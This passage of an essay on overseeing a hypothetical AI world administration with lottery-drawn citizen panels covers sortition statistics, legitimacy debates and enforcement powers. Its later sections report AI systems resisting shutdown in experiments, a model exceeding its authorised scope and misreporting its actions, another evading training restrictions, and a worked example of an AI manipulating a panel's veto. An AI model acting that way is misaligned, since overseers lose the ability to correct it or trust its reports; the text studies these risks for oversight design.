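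Delay would be the most serious limit. The organisers of the 2026 assembly drew its locations in September 2025 and received its recommendations the following March. Six months is acceptable for a river plan but too long for many other decisions. The administration's founding rules could require a standing pool of people who had already agreed to serve, much as Athens kept 6,000 potential jurors. A panel could then start within days. Narrow questions would also take less time than a declaration on the future of the planet.

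Even so, if the administration made a billion decisions a year, 1,000 cases would be only one in a million. Giving every decision its own panel would take 150 billion jurors a year, 25 times the number of adults alive. With so few cases heard, it would matter a great deal who chose them.

When many juries run in parallel, two of them may treat similar cases differently. One jury might reject a transfer of 18 per cent of a country's irrigation water while another approves 22 per cent for a neighbouring river. Courts handle this with appeals and precedent, but juries that give no reasons leave no precedent to follow. Sending one case in twenty to two separate panels would show how often panels disagree and how much a verdict depends on who serves. The extra 50 panels would need only 7,500 more people a year. Frequent disagreement would be a reason to write clearer standards or use bigger panels.

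### Simulated jurors

If AI systems could predict what citizen panels would decide, they could answer far more questions than the panels could. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, suggested something like this in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). In his proposal, real panels would deliberate on a range of value questions with help from AI systems, and researchers would record the discussions. A language model trained on the recordings would then simulate a panel's deliberation on new questions, and further real panels could check its answers. Leike wanted to give AI systems a source of human values to consult, including on questions that come up too often or too quickly for people to meet about them.

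Later research on simulated people gives some support to the idea. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, describes simulations of 1,052 Americans, each built from a two-hour interview. The simulations gave the same answers as the real people to about 69 per cent of the questions tested from a long-running social survey. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81 per cent of their own answers. The simulations therefore reproduced people's answers about 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did.

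That is impressive, but the survey asked for opinions people already held. An oversight jury has to form a view about something unfamiliar after hearing evidence, which often changes people's minds. Simulations can also make people look too much alike. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer survey questions as people with various backgrounds. Its answers were close to those of real respondents on average, but varied less. Small changes to the instructions altered the results, as did repeating the same instructions a few months later. The loss of variety is a serious defect for a jury, because a member who objects for an unusual reason may have noticed something the others missed.

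A simulated juror cannot supply new facts either. A simulation of the farmer whose canal has silted up can draw only on what she mentioned in an interview or what its model has learned elsewhere. An administration that ran the simulation could also misuse its predictions, as it could those of the Habermas Machine, to find a plan that would only just pass.

Even an accurate simulation would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose it decided a million cases a year and matched what real panels would have said 95 per cent of the time. By that standard, it would get about 50,000 cases wrong each year. Real panels could hear 1,000 of the cases, chosen at random, and estimate the error rate to within about one and a half percentage points. They would correct only about 50 of the mistakes, but they would find out if the simulation was getting worse.

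A simulation would be more useful for sorting cases than for deciding them. It could flag plans that divided its simulated jurors and send those plans to real panels. The panels would also have to hear a random sample of the cases on which the simulated jurors all agreed, because otherwise no one would catch a mistake that all the simulated jurors made.

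## Can a few hundred people drawn by lot act for the whole world?

Real panels can misjudge the public too, purely by chance. Suppose 55 per cent of humanity would favour the water plan after hearing the evidence. A random panel of 101 people would have a majority against it about 16 per cent of the time. With 501 members, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, and with 1,001 to under 0.1 per cent. The size of the population hardly matters, since 500 people drawn at random are as good a sample of eight billion as of eight million.

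A bigger panel helps less when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 51 per cent of people favour the plan, a panel of 501 would reject it about a third of the time, and a panel of 1,001 about a quarter of the time. A wrong result also matters less in such cases, because either decision would disappoint about half the world.

Small groups will often have nobody on the panel. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population is missing from a panel of 100 about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A country with 0.1 per cent of the world's people, or about eight million, is missing from a panel of 1,000 equally often, and would be missing from the river panel of 500 about 61 per cent of the time. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would have a member on roughly one such panel in 1,600. If 80 million people live in the river basin, they would fill about five of the 500 seats. The whole panel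 could show what the world thinks of the plan, but five members are too few to show much about what the basin thinks.

### Who accepts the invitation

These figures assume that organisers can draw from everybody on Earth and everyone they draw takes part. No list of the world's adults exists, and one assembled from national registers would miss many refugees and people without papers. Even rich countries need workarounds. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, mention that each German municipality keeps its own population register and that French organisers have dialled random telephone numbers. The Global Assembly started its selection from random points on a map.

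Most people who are invited also decline or never reply, as more than nine in ten did when Brussels asked residents to discuss the city's rubbish. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, say that the volunteers typically differ a great deal from the population. Organisers therefore set quotas (say, 50 women and between 20 and 23 graduates on a panel of 100) and draw a panel of volunteers that meets them.

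Quotas correct only for traits that organisers measure. Suppose half the world trusts the administration, and 10 per cent of those people accept an invitation but only 5 per cent of everyone else does. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then trust it. Without a quota for trust, the panel will probably lean the same way, even if it has the right mix of ages and incomes. A panel of 50,000 would be just as lopsided. Compulsory service, which Bagg wants for his juries, would remove much of this bias but would be hard to enforce worldwide.

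Dropouts can bring the bias back. When a member leaves, organisers can replace her with a reserve of the same age, sex and education. But if she left because she thought the hearings were a sham, her replacement may not share that opinion.

### Sixteen volunteers for two seats

Quotas can also make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance. Suppose organisers need one woman and one man to visit the river, and one of them must live upstream and the other on the coast. Nine upstream women, three upstream men, three coastal women and one coastal man volunteer. With two places for sixteen volunteers, an equal chance would be 12.5 per cent each. But an upstream woman can serve only with the coastal man, and only one can serve at a time, so giving all nine that chance would require him to serve 112.5 per cent of the time.

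In 2021, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a method in *Nature* for making the chances as equal as the quotas allow. Organisers now use it widely, but they first have to decide what "as equal as possible" means, and Baharav and Flanigan compare several answers. Leximin raises the lowest chance as far as it will go. Minimax lowers the highest. Their own rule, Goldilocks, limits both by making this sum as small as possible:

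highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

De Azevedo and Gölz offer a different approach, MaxEntropy, which makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. The effect is the same as drawing people at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel passes. For the sixteen volunteers, the four rules give these chances:

| Rule | Coastal man | Each upstream woman | Each other volunteer |
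|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 75% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Minimax | 25% | 2.8% on average | 25% |
| Goldilocks | 37.5% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| MaxEntropy | 50% | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Leximin looks fairest when everyone tells the truth, but people can gain by lying. An upstream man who guesses that coastal men are scarce and claims to be one raises his chance of selection from 8.3 to 37.5 per cent. Under Minimax, he gains nothing by lying, but that rule could also give one upstream woman a 25 per cent chance and the other eight none. Under Goldilocks, the lie raises his chance only from about 21 to 27 per cent. MaxEntropy does worse in this example, since the lie raises his chance to 37.5 per cent, though de Azevedo and Gölz prove that it resists lying well in large pools.

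Larger pools reduce the conflict between these aims. In data from real assemblies, Baharav and Flanigan found that Goldilocks usually came close to the best possible values for both the lowest and the highest chance of selection among volunteers. Organisers can check where a volunteer lives, but they can't check every trait they might balance. The Global Assembly, for example, balanced its members by their attitude to climate change, which anyone can misreport. For a panel able to block a plan worth billions, verifiable quotas would be safer, even if the panel then resembled the world a little less.

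MaxEntropy also leaves organisers no choices that could favour anyone once they have set the quotas. The result is as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which makes bribery harder. The method worked on 78 of the 86 real lotteries that de Azevedo and Gölz tried, and failed only where there were unusually many quotas.

### Why the administration must not run the lottery

Someone who runs the lottery in private can cheat without breaking any quota. Suppose 55 per cent of the volunteers would reject the water plan. An honestly drawn panel of 101 would then approve it about 16 per cent of the time. If the organiser secretly ran the draw ten times and announced only the panel most favourable to the plan, the chance of approval would rise to about 82 per cent. With 501 members, a 90 per cent chance of approval would take around 200 secret draws, which a computer could do almost instantly. Nobody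 could detect the fraud by examining the panel, because it would have the right mix of people and would have come from a genuine lottery.

This trick requires a good guess at how each volunteer would vote, and the administration would be better able than anyone to make one. Like a secretariat that steers a panel, it might use the trick without bad motives.

Holding the draw in public prevents organisers from secretly repeating it. Baharav and Flanigan describe a method in which organisers publish an anonymised list of panels, usually 1,000, and then pick one in a live lottery. A volunteer who finds herself on 40 of the 1,000 panels knows before the draw that her chance of being selected is 4 per cent.

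For the river, each of the four governments could seal a number from 0 to 999 in an envelope. Officials would open the envelopes together, add the numbers and use the last three digits of the total to pick the panel. If even one government had chosen its number at random and kept it secret, the other three could not steer the result.

But these checks cover only the final step. The 1,000 panels could all be full of people who support the plan, or the invitations might never have reached a district that opposes it. Outsiders would also have to inspect the software, the quotas and the invitations, and confirm that the volunteers exist. If the administration kept the only population register, it could influence every draw by leaving people off the register, so another body would need to keep its own.

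### Counting people or counting countries

A worldwide lottery needs a rule for dividing seats among countries. Stutzer and Frey start with equal weight for every citizen, while AIRA would give each country six members. Under AIRA's rule, a person in Tuvalu would be more than 100,000 times as likely to be chosen as a person in India. The less populous half of the world's countries, which together have under 5 per cent of its people, would fill half the seats. Giving everyone the same chance would leave most of those countries without a member on most panels. One compromise would be to allot seats in proportion to the square root of population, so that a country with a hundred times as many people as another would get ten times as many seats.

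For the river, it also matters where the organisers draw members from. Suppose 50 million of the basin's 80 million people live in the country at the mouth, the only one that gains water. If the panel were drawn from the basin by population, most members would come from that country. Giving each country equal seats would cut its share to a quarter, but the members would still have a stake in the result. Drawing from the whole world avoids this, since about 495 of the 500 members would live outside the basin. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory*, points out that courts similarly exclude jurors who are likely to be biased and do not try to make the jury resemble the population.

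An oversight jury mainly needs to be impartial, but an assembly that sets the rules has to resemble the people who will live under them. It would make sense for the assembly to represent regions in proportion to their population, perhaps also requiring that members from most regions agree.

Members from authoritarian states pose a problem under any division of seats. Suppose 150 people on a 500-member panel come from countries whose governments tell them to approve a plan, and all 150 obey. About 72 per cent of the other members would then have to vote against the plan to stop it. Excluding those countries would prevent this, but it would also deny a voice to people who already have little say at home.

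A secret ballot protects members better. A member can promise her government one thing and vote for another, provided nobody publishes the votes country by country. Holding the hearings abroad would also help, because a government can listen in on a video call. Neither measure helps if the government has chosen the "random" members, or if speaking in the discussion is enough to make members fear for their families.

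### Assemblies drawn from other assemblies

In *Federated Assemblies* (2024), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues propose building a global assembly from local ones. Two cities that each have an assembly could form a joint one by drawing its members from both. Joint assemblies could then combine in the same way, up to a global one. People could also form assemblies around an issue, such as climate change, and belong to several at once.

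Everyone who signs up can still have an equal chance of reaching the top. Suppose one country on the river has 5 million people, another has 20 million, and each has an assembly of 100. A joint assembly of 100 would take 20 members from the smaller country's assembly and 80 from the larger one's. A person's chance of sitting on it would be

(100 ÷ 5,000,000) × (20 ÷ 100) = 4 in a million

in the smaller country, and

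(100 ÷ 20,000,000) × (80 ÷ 100) = 4 in a million

in the larger. Keeping the chances equal is much harder when people belong to several assemblies, and most of the paper deals with that case.

A federation could start a new panel quickly, because its members would already have volunteered and gained some experience. Halpern and colleagues also suggest it could keep out fake identities, since people in a small community know who is real. They acknowledge that somebody would have to set up, manage and fund the assemblies.

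The design would not help Tuvalu, because it guarantees each assembly only its proportional share of seats, rounded down, which for Tuvalu is zero. It also passes on the faults of the lower assemblies. People who never sign up locally can't reach the global level, and a government that controlled its national assembly would control everyone that assembly sent upward. Bribery would also be easier, because an outsider would know the few hundred people from whom the next panel could be drawn.

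### Must everyone else defer blindly?

Even a perfect sample leaves almost everyone in the world bound by the decision of people they did not choose. Lafont argues that supporters of binding panels rely on two claims that undermine each other. They claim that a panel mirrors the public, and that hearing and discussing evidence filters out ignorance and prejudice. But the more the members change their minds, the less they resemble the public, which has not heard the evidence. An outsider also cannot assume that she would have changed her mind in the same direction. If all 500 members of the river panel hear the same evidence and then approve the plan by 300 votes to 200, she has no particular reason to think she would have joined the 300.

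Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls accepting such a decision "blind deference". She means deferring to people without any reason to expect them to decide as you would have if you had thought about it with the relevant information. Knowing little about the subject doesn't by itself make deference blind, because a voter who knows nothing about rivers can still rely on a party that shares her values. Agreeing to defer doesn't make deference less blind, since people could also agree to obey a dictator.

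Lafont concedes a point that helps the case for panels. The political theorist Robert Goodin asked her about a citizen who accepts majority rule because, under certain conditions, it gives people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen is not deferring blindly. A large random panel would usually decide as most people would after hearing the same evidence, so the citizen could accept its verdicts for much the same reason. This reasoning applies only to people who expect to be in the informed majority more often than not. Upstream farmers who lose every vote about water can't expect that, although they would probably lose a worldwide referendum too.

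Before a referendum, however, the farmers could campaign. This matters to Lafont and Urbinati, who in *The Lottocratic Mentality* reject the vision of a unified global order in which problem-solving assemblies drawn by lot replace electoral competition. According to *The Oasis and the Mirage*, Pénigaud de Mourgues's review of the book, they argue that an equal chance of ruling is not political equality. Voters choose between programmes and so together shape what their representatives can do, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same tiny chance of imposing decisions on everyone else. Lafont and Urbinati also think that anyone who claims a panel embodies the people is assuming that the people largely agree, as they believe populists do.

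Jakobi (2019), in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy*, replies that an equal chance in a lottery is as egalitarian as an equal vote. On average, each person does have the same share of the decision either way. In a referendum of six billion adults, each has one six-billionth of the decision, and with a panel of 500, each has one chance in 12 million of holding one five-hundredth of it. But people the lottery passes over have no formal part in the decision, while those who vote and lose have taken part and can try to persuade others before the next vote.

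Pénigaud de Mourgues, who has observed two French citizens' assemblies, thinks the book misdescribes its opponents, since hardly anyone claims that resembling other people gives them a right to be obeyed. He expects that an assembly with power would have to justify its decisions publicly, because it would have no other way to win consent. That seems right for a panel that governments can ignore, but a panel with a binding veto could manage without much consent.

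Giving a jury a narrow mandate removes more of the objection. A jury that only applies a rule the public has already settled is not choosing values for everyone else. The upstream farmers need to know only that the jurors were honest and understood the evidence. But words such as "reasonable" in the rule would still let jurors apply their own values, and somebody has to write the rule. If a panel drawn by lot writes it, the objection applies in full to that panel.

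According to Pénigaud de Mourgues, Lafont and Urbinati themselves support a way round this. Citizens would start a proposal, a panel would select and amend what goes on the ballot, and all citizens would vote on the result. The people of the river basin could vote this way on how much irrigation water a country may lose, and juries could then apply the rule. A worldwide vote on every important rule would be far harder to organise, and the administration would have to be kept out of counting the votes.

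Lafont's argument is strongest against replacing a working democracy with panels. Under a world administration without elections, people would already be deferring blindly to its AI systems. A panel that could only veto decisions would reduce that deference, even if it could not claim to speak for everyone.

### What the public thinks of binding panels

People seem to like citizen panels but to be less keen on giving them power. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, surveyed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Each respondent saw five pairs of imaginary panels, whose features varied at random, and chose one from each pair. A panel that made binding decisions was 4.1 percentage points less likely to be chosen than one that advised elected officials. A panel that mixed citizens with politicians and other officials was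 5.7 points more likely to be chosen than one made up only of citizens.

These differences are modest and do not show that most people reject binding panels. On average, respondents rated panels 4.85 out of 7 as a way to involve citizens in decisions. People who had served on a panel, or who trusted other citizens to make political decisions, were more open to giving panels binding power. But all three countries are wealthy democracies, where the alternative to a panel is an elected parliament. The answers might differ if the alternative were an AI system, or if the panel included people from the other side of the world.

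People also care who sits on a panel. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* describes research on a panel that considered whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. People gave priority to members who shared the characteristic most relevant to the question, in this case identifying as unionist or nationalist. In related research that Lafont discusses, people also wanted the opposing camp on the panel. A river panel with five members from the basin would probably fail this test. Reserving 20 seats for each of the four countries would give the basin 80 members, but the other 420 could still outvote them.

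Goldberg and colleagues also found that respondents preferred panels of about 500 to panels of about 20, and clear majorities of around 71 per cent to narrow ones of around 52. The statistics support both preferences. If the world were evenly divided on the water plan, a random panel of 501 would produce a 60 per cent majority against it less than once in 100,000 draws. Requiring 60 per cent to block a plan would almost rule out a veto by chance, but it would favour the administration when a narrow majority of the world opposed the plan. If between 50 and 60 per cent of the panel voted against the plan, it could instead go to a second panel.

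## What would make the administration obey a panel?

Suppose 310 of the 500 members vote against the water plan, enough for a veto even if the rules require 60 per cent. The administration's software controls the gates on the river, so the vote has an effect only if the software leaves them as they are or somebody can stop it from moving them.

### Six powers and who must act on them

A panel could hold any of six powers. Some require only that the administration refrain from acting, while others require many people to do something difficult.

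| Power | Who must act for it to take effect | If the panel does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The administration, by changing its plan | The plan goes ahead |
| Delay | The administration, by waiting | The plan goes ahead on time |
| Veto | The administration, by dropping the plan | The plan goes ahead |
| Recall | Whoever appoints or installs a successor | Those in charge stay |
| Reauthorization | The panel, to renew a power; whoever controls the gates and computers, to enforce a lapse | The power ends |
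| Shutdown | The operators of every site where the system runs, and whoever takes over its work | The system keeps running |

A panel that can only advise depends most on the administration's goodwill. Rost's example is the European Union's "yellow card". If national parliaments with a third of the votes object within eight weeks that a proposed law oversteps the EU's role, the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. After twelve parliaments objected to a proposal in 2012, the Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments. Advice lacks what Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, calls "authoritative corrigibility", a link between evidence of a mistake and a body that can require a response and carry out the correction.

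A veto is easier to obey and to check. If a panel vetoes moving a river's floodgates, for example, anyone there can see whether they have moved. A shutdown is the hardest order to carry out. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order took effect because one company controlled access and complied. A worldwide administration might run in hundreds of data centres, and Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

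A panel would need more than legal authority to make the administration obey. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, and he kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing for AI agents was usually the technical means to do it. Of forty laws and other governance instruments he surveyed, only seven had binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained who should coordinate a stop or when the system could restart.

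Somebody also needs a clear duty to act. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button.

### What happens if the panel cannot decide?

Under a reauthorization rule, a power lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. The administration therefore loses the power if the panel does nothing, whereas a veto rule would let it proceed.

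If the river panel splits 250 to 250 under a veto rule, it has not blocked the plan, so the administration moves the water. Under reauthorization, the same vote ends the administration's power to divide the river, because the panel has not renewed it. An odd number of members would prevent ties, but the panel could still deadlock if renewal required 60 per cent and only 56 per cent agreed.

The default also determines who gains from stalling. An administration facing a veto benefits if hearings start late or members leave confused. If it needs a renewal, it could lose its power because of the same problems, so it has a reason to convene the panel and answer its questions. This is the best argument for reauthorization, especially when a panel would struggle to detect breaches by itself.

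But if the administration also runs the pumps and treatment works for the basin's 80 million people, letting its authority lapse at midnight could leave taps dry within days. The panel's members would know this and would probably renew the authority whatever the administration had done. They would lack what Tran calls "retained option value", which means still having a workable alternative. A government that wants to leave a cloud provider can face a milder form of the problem, because it may have to rewrite its software, move large datasets and retrain its staff.

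A lapse would be more credible if the administration lost only its power to change how the water is divided, while the pumps kept running and the gates stayed at the last settings a panel had approved. A tied vote would then have the same effect as a successful veto. Perez recommends fallbacks that do not depend on AI. For the river, engineers from the four countries could run the gates themselves for a week each year, so they would know how to take over.

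Frequent renewals also make an accidental refusal more likely. If 55 per cent of the world wants to renew a power, a random panel of 501 will still refuse about 1.2 per cent of the time. With a vote every year, the chance of at least one such refusal in fifty years is about 46 per cent. If the power lapsed only after two separately drawn panels had refused, the chance of an accidental lapse over the same period would be below 1 per cent.

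The Romans set a similar deadline. They gave a dictator full authority in an emergency for at most six months, and in 458 BCE Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because the dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else and lived among people who could punish him for staying on. Without such pressure, emergency powers tend to last and spread. An AI system does not face this social pressure, so a deadline works only if the system stops on its own when the date comes or somebody can make it stop.

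### Why a capable system might resist

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by those entitled to order them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why a capable system may not be. A system built to pursue a goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run, which gives it a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing the goal. Even a system that sincerely tries to carry out its mandate may therefore resist correction. For example, a system that wants to share water fairly has a reason to prevent a panel's veto if it calculates that the veto would ruin the coast.

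Soares and colleagues study the simple case of a system with a shutdown button. The system should do its job until somebody presses the button, and then shut down. It should neither prevent the press nor cause it, and any new systems it builds should obey the button too.

Rewarding the system for shutting down seems an obvious solution, but the reward has to be the right size. Apply this to a veto, with invented numbers. Carrying out the water plan is worth 100 points to the system, and the chance of a veto is 50 per cent. The system can mislead the panel to cut that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. Either kind of manipulation takes effort, which reduces the value of the plan to 95 points if it goes ahead. The system can then expect these scores:

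| Points for accepting a veto | Honest hearing | Manipulate to avoid a veto | Manipulate to get a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 125 | 100.5 | 144.5 |

If the system receives a reward of 20 for being overruled, it does best by misleading the panel into approving its plan. If the reward is 150, it does best by getting itself overruled, perhaps by proposing something terrible. A reward of 100 removes both incentives, but only because it exactly equals the value of the plan. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions.

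They also doubt that penalties for deception would work, because a system with a reason to mislead people would look for methods the definition of deception did not cover. They think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". An administration that could out-argue any human debater would have many such methods to try.

### What a panel's authority rests on

Rost identifies three conditions under which the administration might accept correction. Its aims might lead it to do so, but then its builders must already have solved the problem of giving it the right aims. Its design might make the constraints impossible to avoid, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system of this kind. Or it might be too weak to resist, in which case it is not the superhuman administration that made oversight so difficult. Rost adds that a system might accept correction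 because it concludes on its own that it governs better when people trust it, though he is unsure whether this differs from the first condition.

A panel has authority only if at least one of these conditions holds, and the panel cannot create any of them. If the system is disposed to accept correction, a simple vote can stop the water plan. If none of the conditions holds, adding recall and shutdown powers makes no difference.

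A system designed to accept correction would still need a way to identify whose corrections to accept. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to legitimate authorities, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions, including malicious ones. The paper calls it an unsolved problem to design a system that defers to legitimate authority and also keeps ethical limits against misuse. The safety rules for Anthropic's Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, similarly protect the ability of "legitimate principals" to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems.

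If the administration judged for itself whether a panel was "legitimate", it could ignore a verdict because it sincerely believed that lobbyists had bribed the members. If it obeyed anyone who claimed to speak for a panel, an impostor could take control of the river. It would be safer for the administration to check something that leaves little to judgment, such as whether three of the four governments and an independent auditor have certified the draw and the count.

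### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that a system that maximises a single score cannot satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a broad class of situations. Nayebi's alternative uses five scores in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In a one-step model, such a system always waits for permission. But no general test can determine, for every system an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever violate these conditions.

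Nayebi also shows that an obedient system may not benefit people. The proof that people benefit assumes an overseer who stops the system whenever stopping has the better expected result. A panel far less capable than the system could not do this reliably, and a perfectly corrigible administration would carry out any bad plan the panel approved.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method for modifying any goal so that a system pursuing it will accept updates. An earlier result showed that a system unsure of what a person wants will allow shutdown, but only if it is already trying to serve that person.

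Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance needs stronger assumptions and more evidence. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told them to allow it, the figure fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its figure to 2 per cent. Clear instructions therefore made these models much more likely to allow shutdown, though nothing important was at stake in the task and newer models have since replaced all three.

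Thorstad adds that a request to stop is evidence that something may be wrong, so a system that cares about people should take it seriously. This argument works less well for a panel. The administration might reasonably treat 500 lay people's doubts about its groundwater model as poor evidence about groundwater. Their vote is much better evidence of how much risk people are willing to accept, so the administration would have more reason to heed a veto based on values than one based on disputed facts.

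Some remedies make systems less useful. One method trains a system to have no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad shows that in a simple game, such a system may give up coins it could have collected by running longer. That loss might be worth accepting in an automated official whose power is supposed to expire.

Recent commercial models show that greater capability does not guarantee obedience. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,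 as saying that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off. The model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI struggled to limit that persistence.

These tests did not show the model resisting shutdown, and OpenAI could withhold it easily because nobody yet depended on it. A system already managing the world's rivers would be much harder to withdraw.

Some failures would also need a response before a panel could meet. On 20 September, another OpenAI model got round restrictions meant to keep it offline during training. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. As with a cracking dam, the people on duty would have to act immediately and account for their decisions to a panel afterwards.

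### How do you recall software?

Stutzer and Frey designed recall for human managers. Rost points out that replacing personnel "has no analogue" when the official is not a person. At least three substitutes exist, but they do different things.

The panel could have the system replaced. This may be easier than replacing a person, since an older version might still be available. However, a new system from the same maker might have the same fault. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI would keep refining the shelved model's underlying system, which could help shape later versions. That is sensible product development, but a recalled administration could return in the same way under another name. The panel would need a choice of systems from different makers, and the outgoing system should not design its successor.

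Retraining is better suited to a specific fault, such as treating farmland as spare flood storage. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it trained a filter to block the method shown to bypass its safeguards, then restored one of the models it had withdrawn. Fixing a known fault does not show that there are no others. A panel could say what had to change, but specialists would have to do the retraining and test the result on cases not used in training.

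Of the substitutes for ordinary recall, removing the people responsible is the most similar and the only one likely to deter anyone. It makes sense if managers ignored warnings or gave the system bad instructions. But if nobody could have foreseen the fault, an engineer would lose her job and the system would keep making the same mistake. A recall motion should specify the remedy, because a majority might agree that the administration had failed but split three ways over what to do.

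### Protecting members from bribes and threats

Once the administration obeys a panel's verdicts, the members' votes are worth buying. A large panel is harder to bribe. If a panel of 11 opposes a plan by 6 to 5, a briber has to change one vote, but if a panel of 501 opposes it by 276 to 225, he has to change 26. If each person he approaches has a 10 per cent chance of reporting him, the chance that all 26 keep quiet is about 6 per cent.

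A secret ballot prevents a briber from checking whether the members he paid voted as promised. He could instead offer every member $100,000 if the plan passes. But on an evenly divided panel of 501, one vote decides the result only about 3.6 per cent of the time, so changing her vote would raise a member's expected payment by only about $3,600. The offer would also cost him $50 million if the plan passed, though someone with billions at stake might pay that. The administration could legally make a similar offer by promising to approve new hospitals in the members' home towns if the plan passed.

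Short terms leave less time to find and pressure members. In Florence between 1328 and 1530, according to Stutzer and Frey, members of the city government drawn by lot sometimes served for only two months. A river panel could sit for about as long, but it could not finish in a single day as an Athenian jury did, so organisers might also keep its members' names secret until after the verdict. Stutzer and Frey doubt that secrecy works when governments run the draw. To keep the names from the administration, a separate body running the draw would also have to book travel, hire interpreters and pay the members without using the administration's systems.

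Secrecy also makes it harder to check the panel for problems. If nobody knows who the members are, journalists cannot discover that one of them owns land the decision would affect, or that some of them were made up. Publishing the names later would allow some of this scrutiny, but members who expected to be named might still fear revenge.

As a compromise, inspectors from several governments could check the members' identities and financial interests before the hearings. The panel could publish its evidence, reasons and vote total with the verdict, and its members' names a year later, except for those in danger. Many of the members left unnamed would probably come from authoritarian countries, where outsiders have the most reason to check that the selection was honest.
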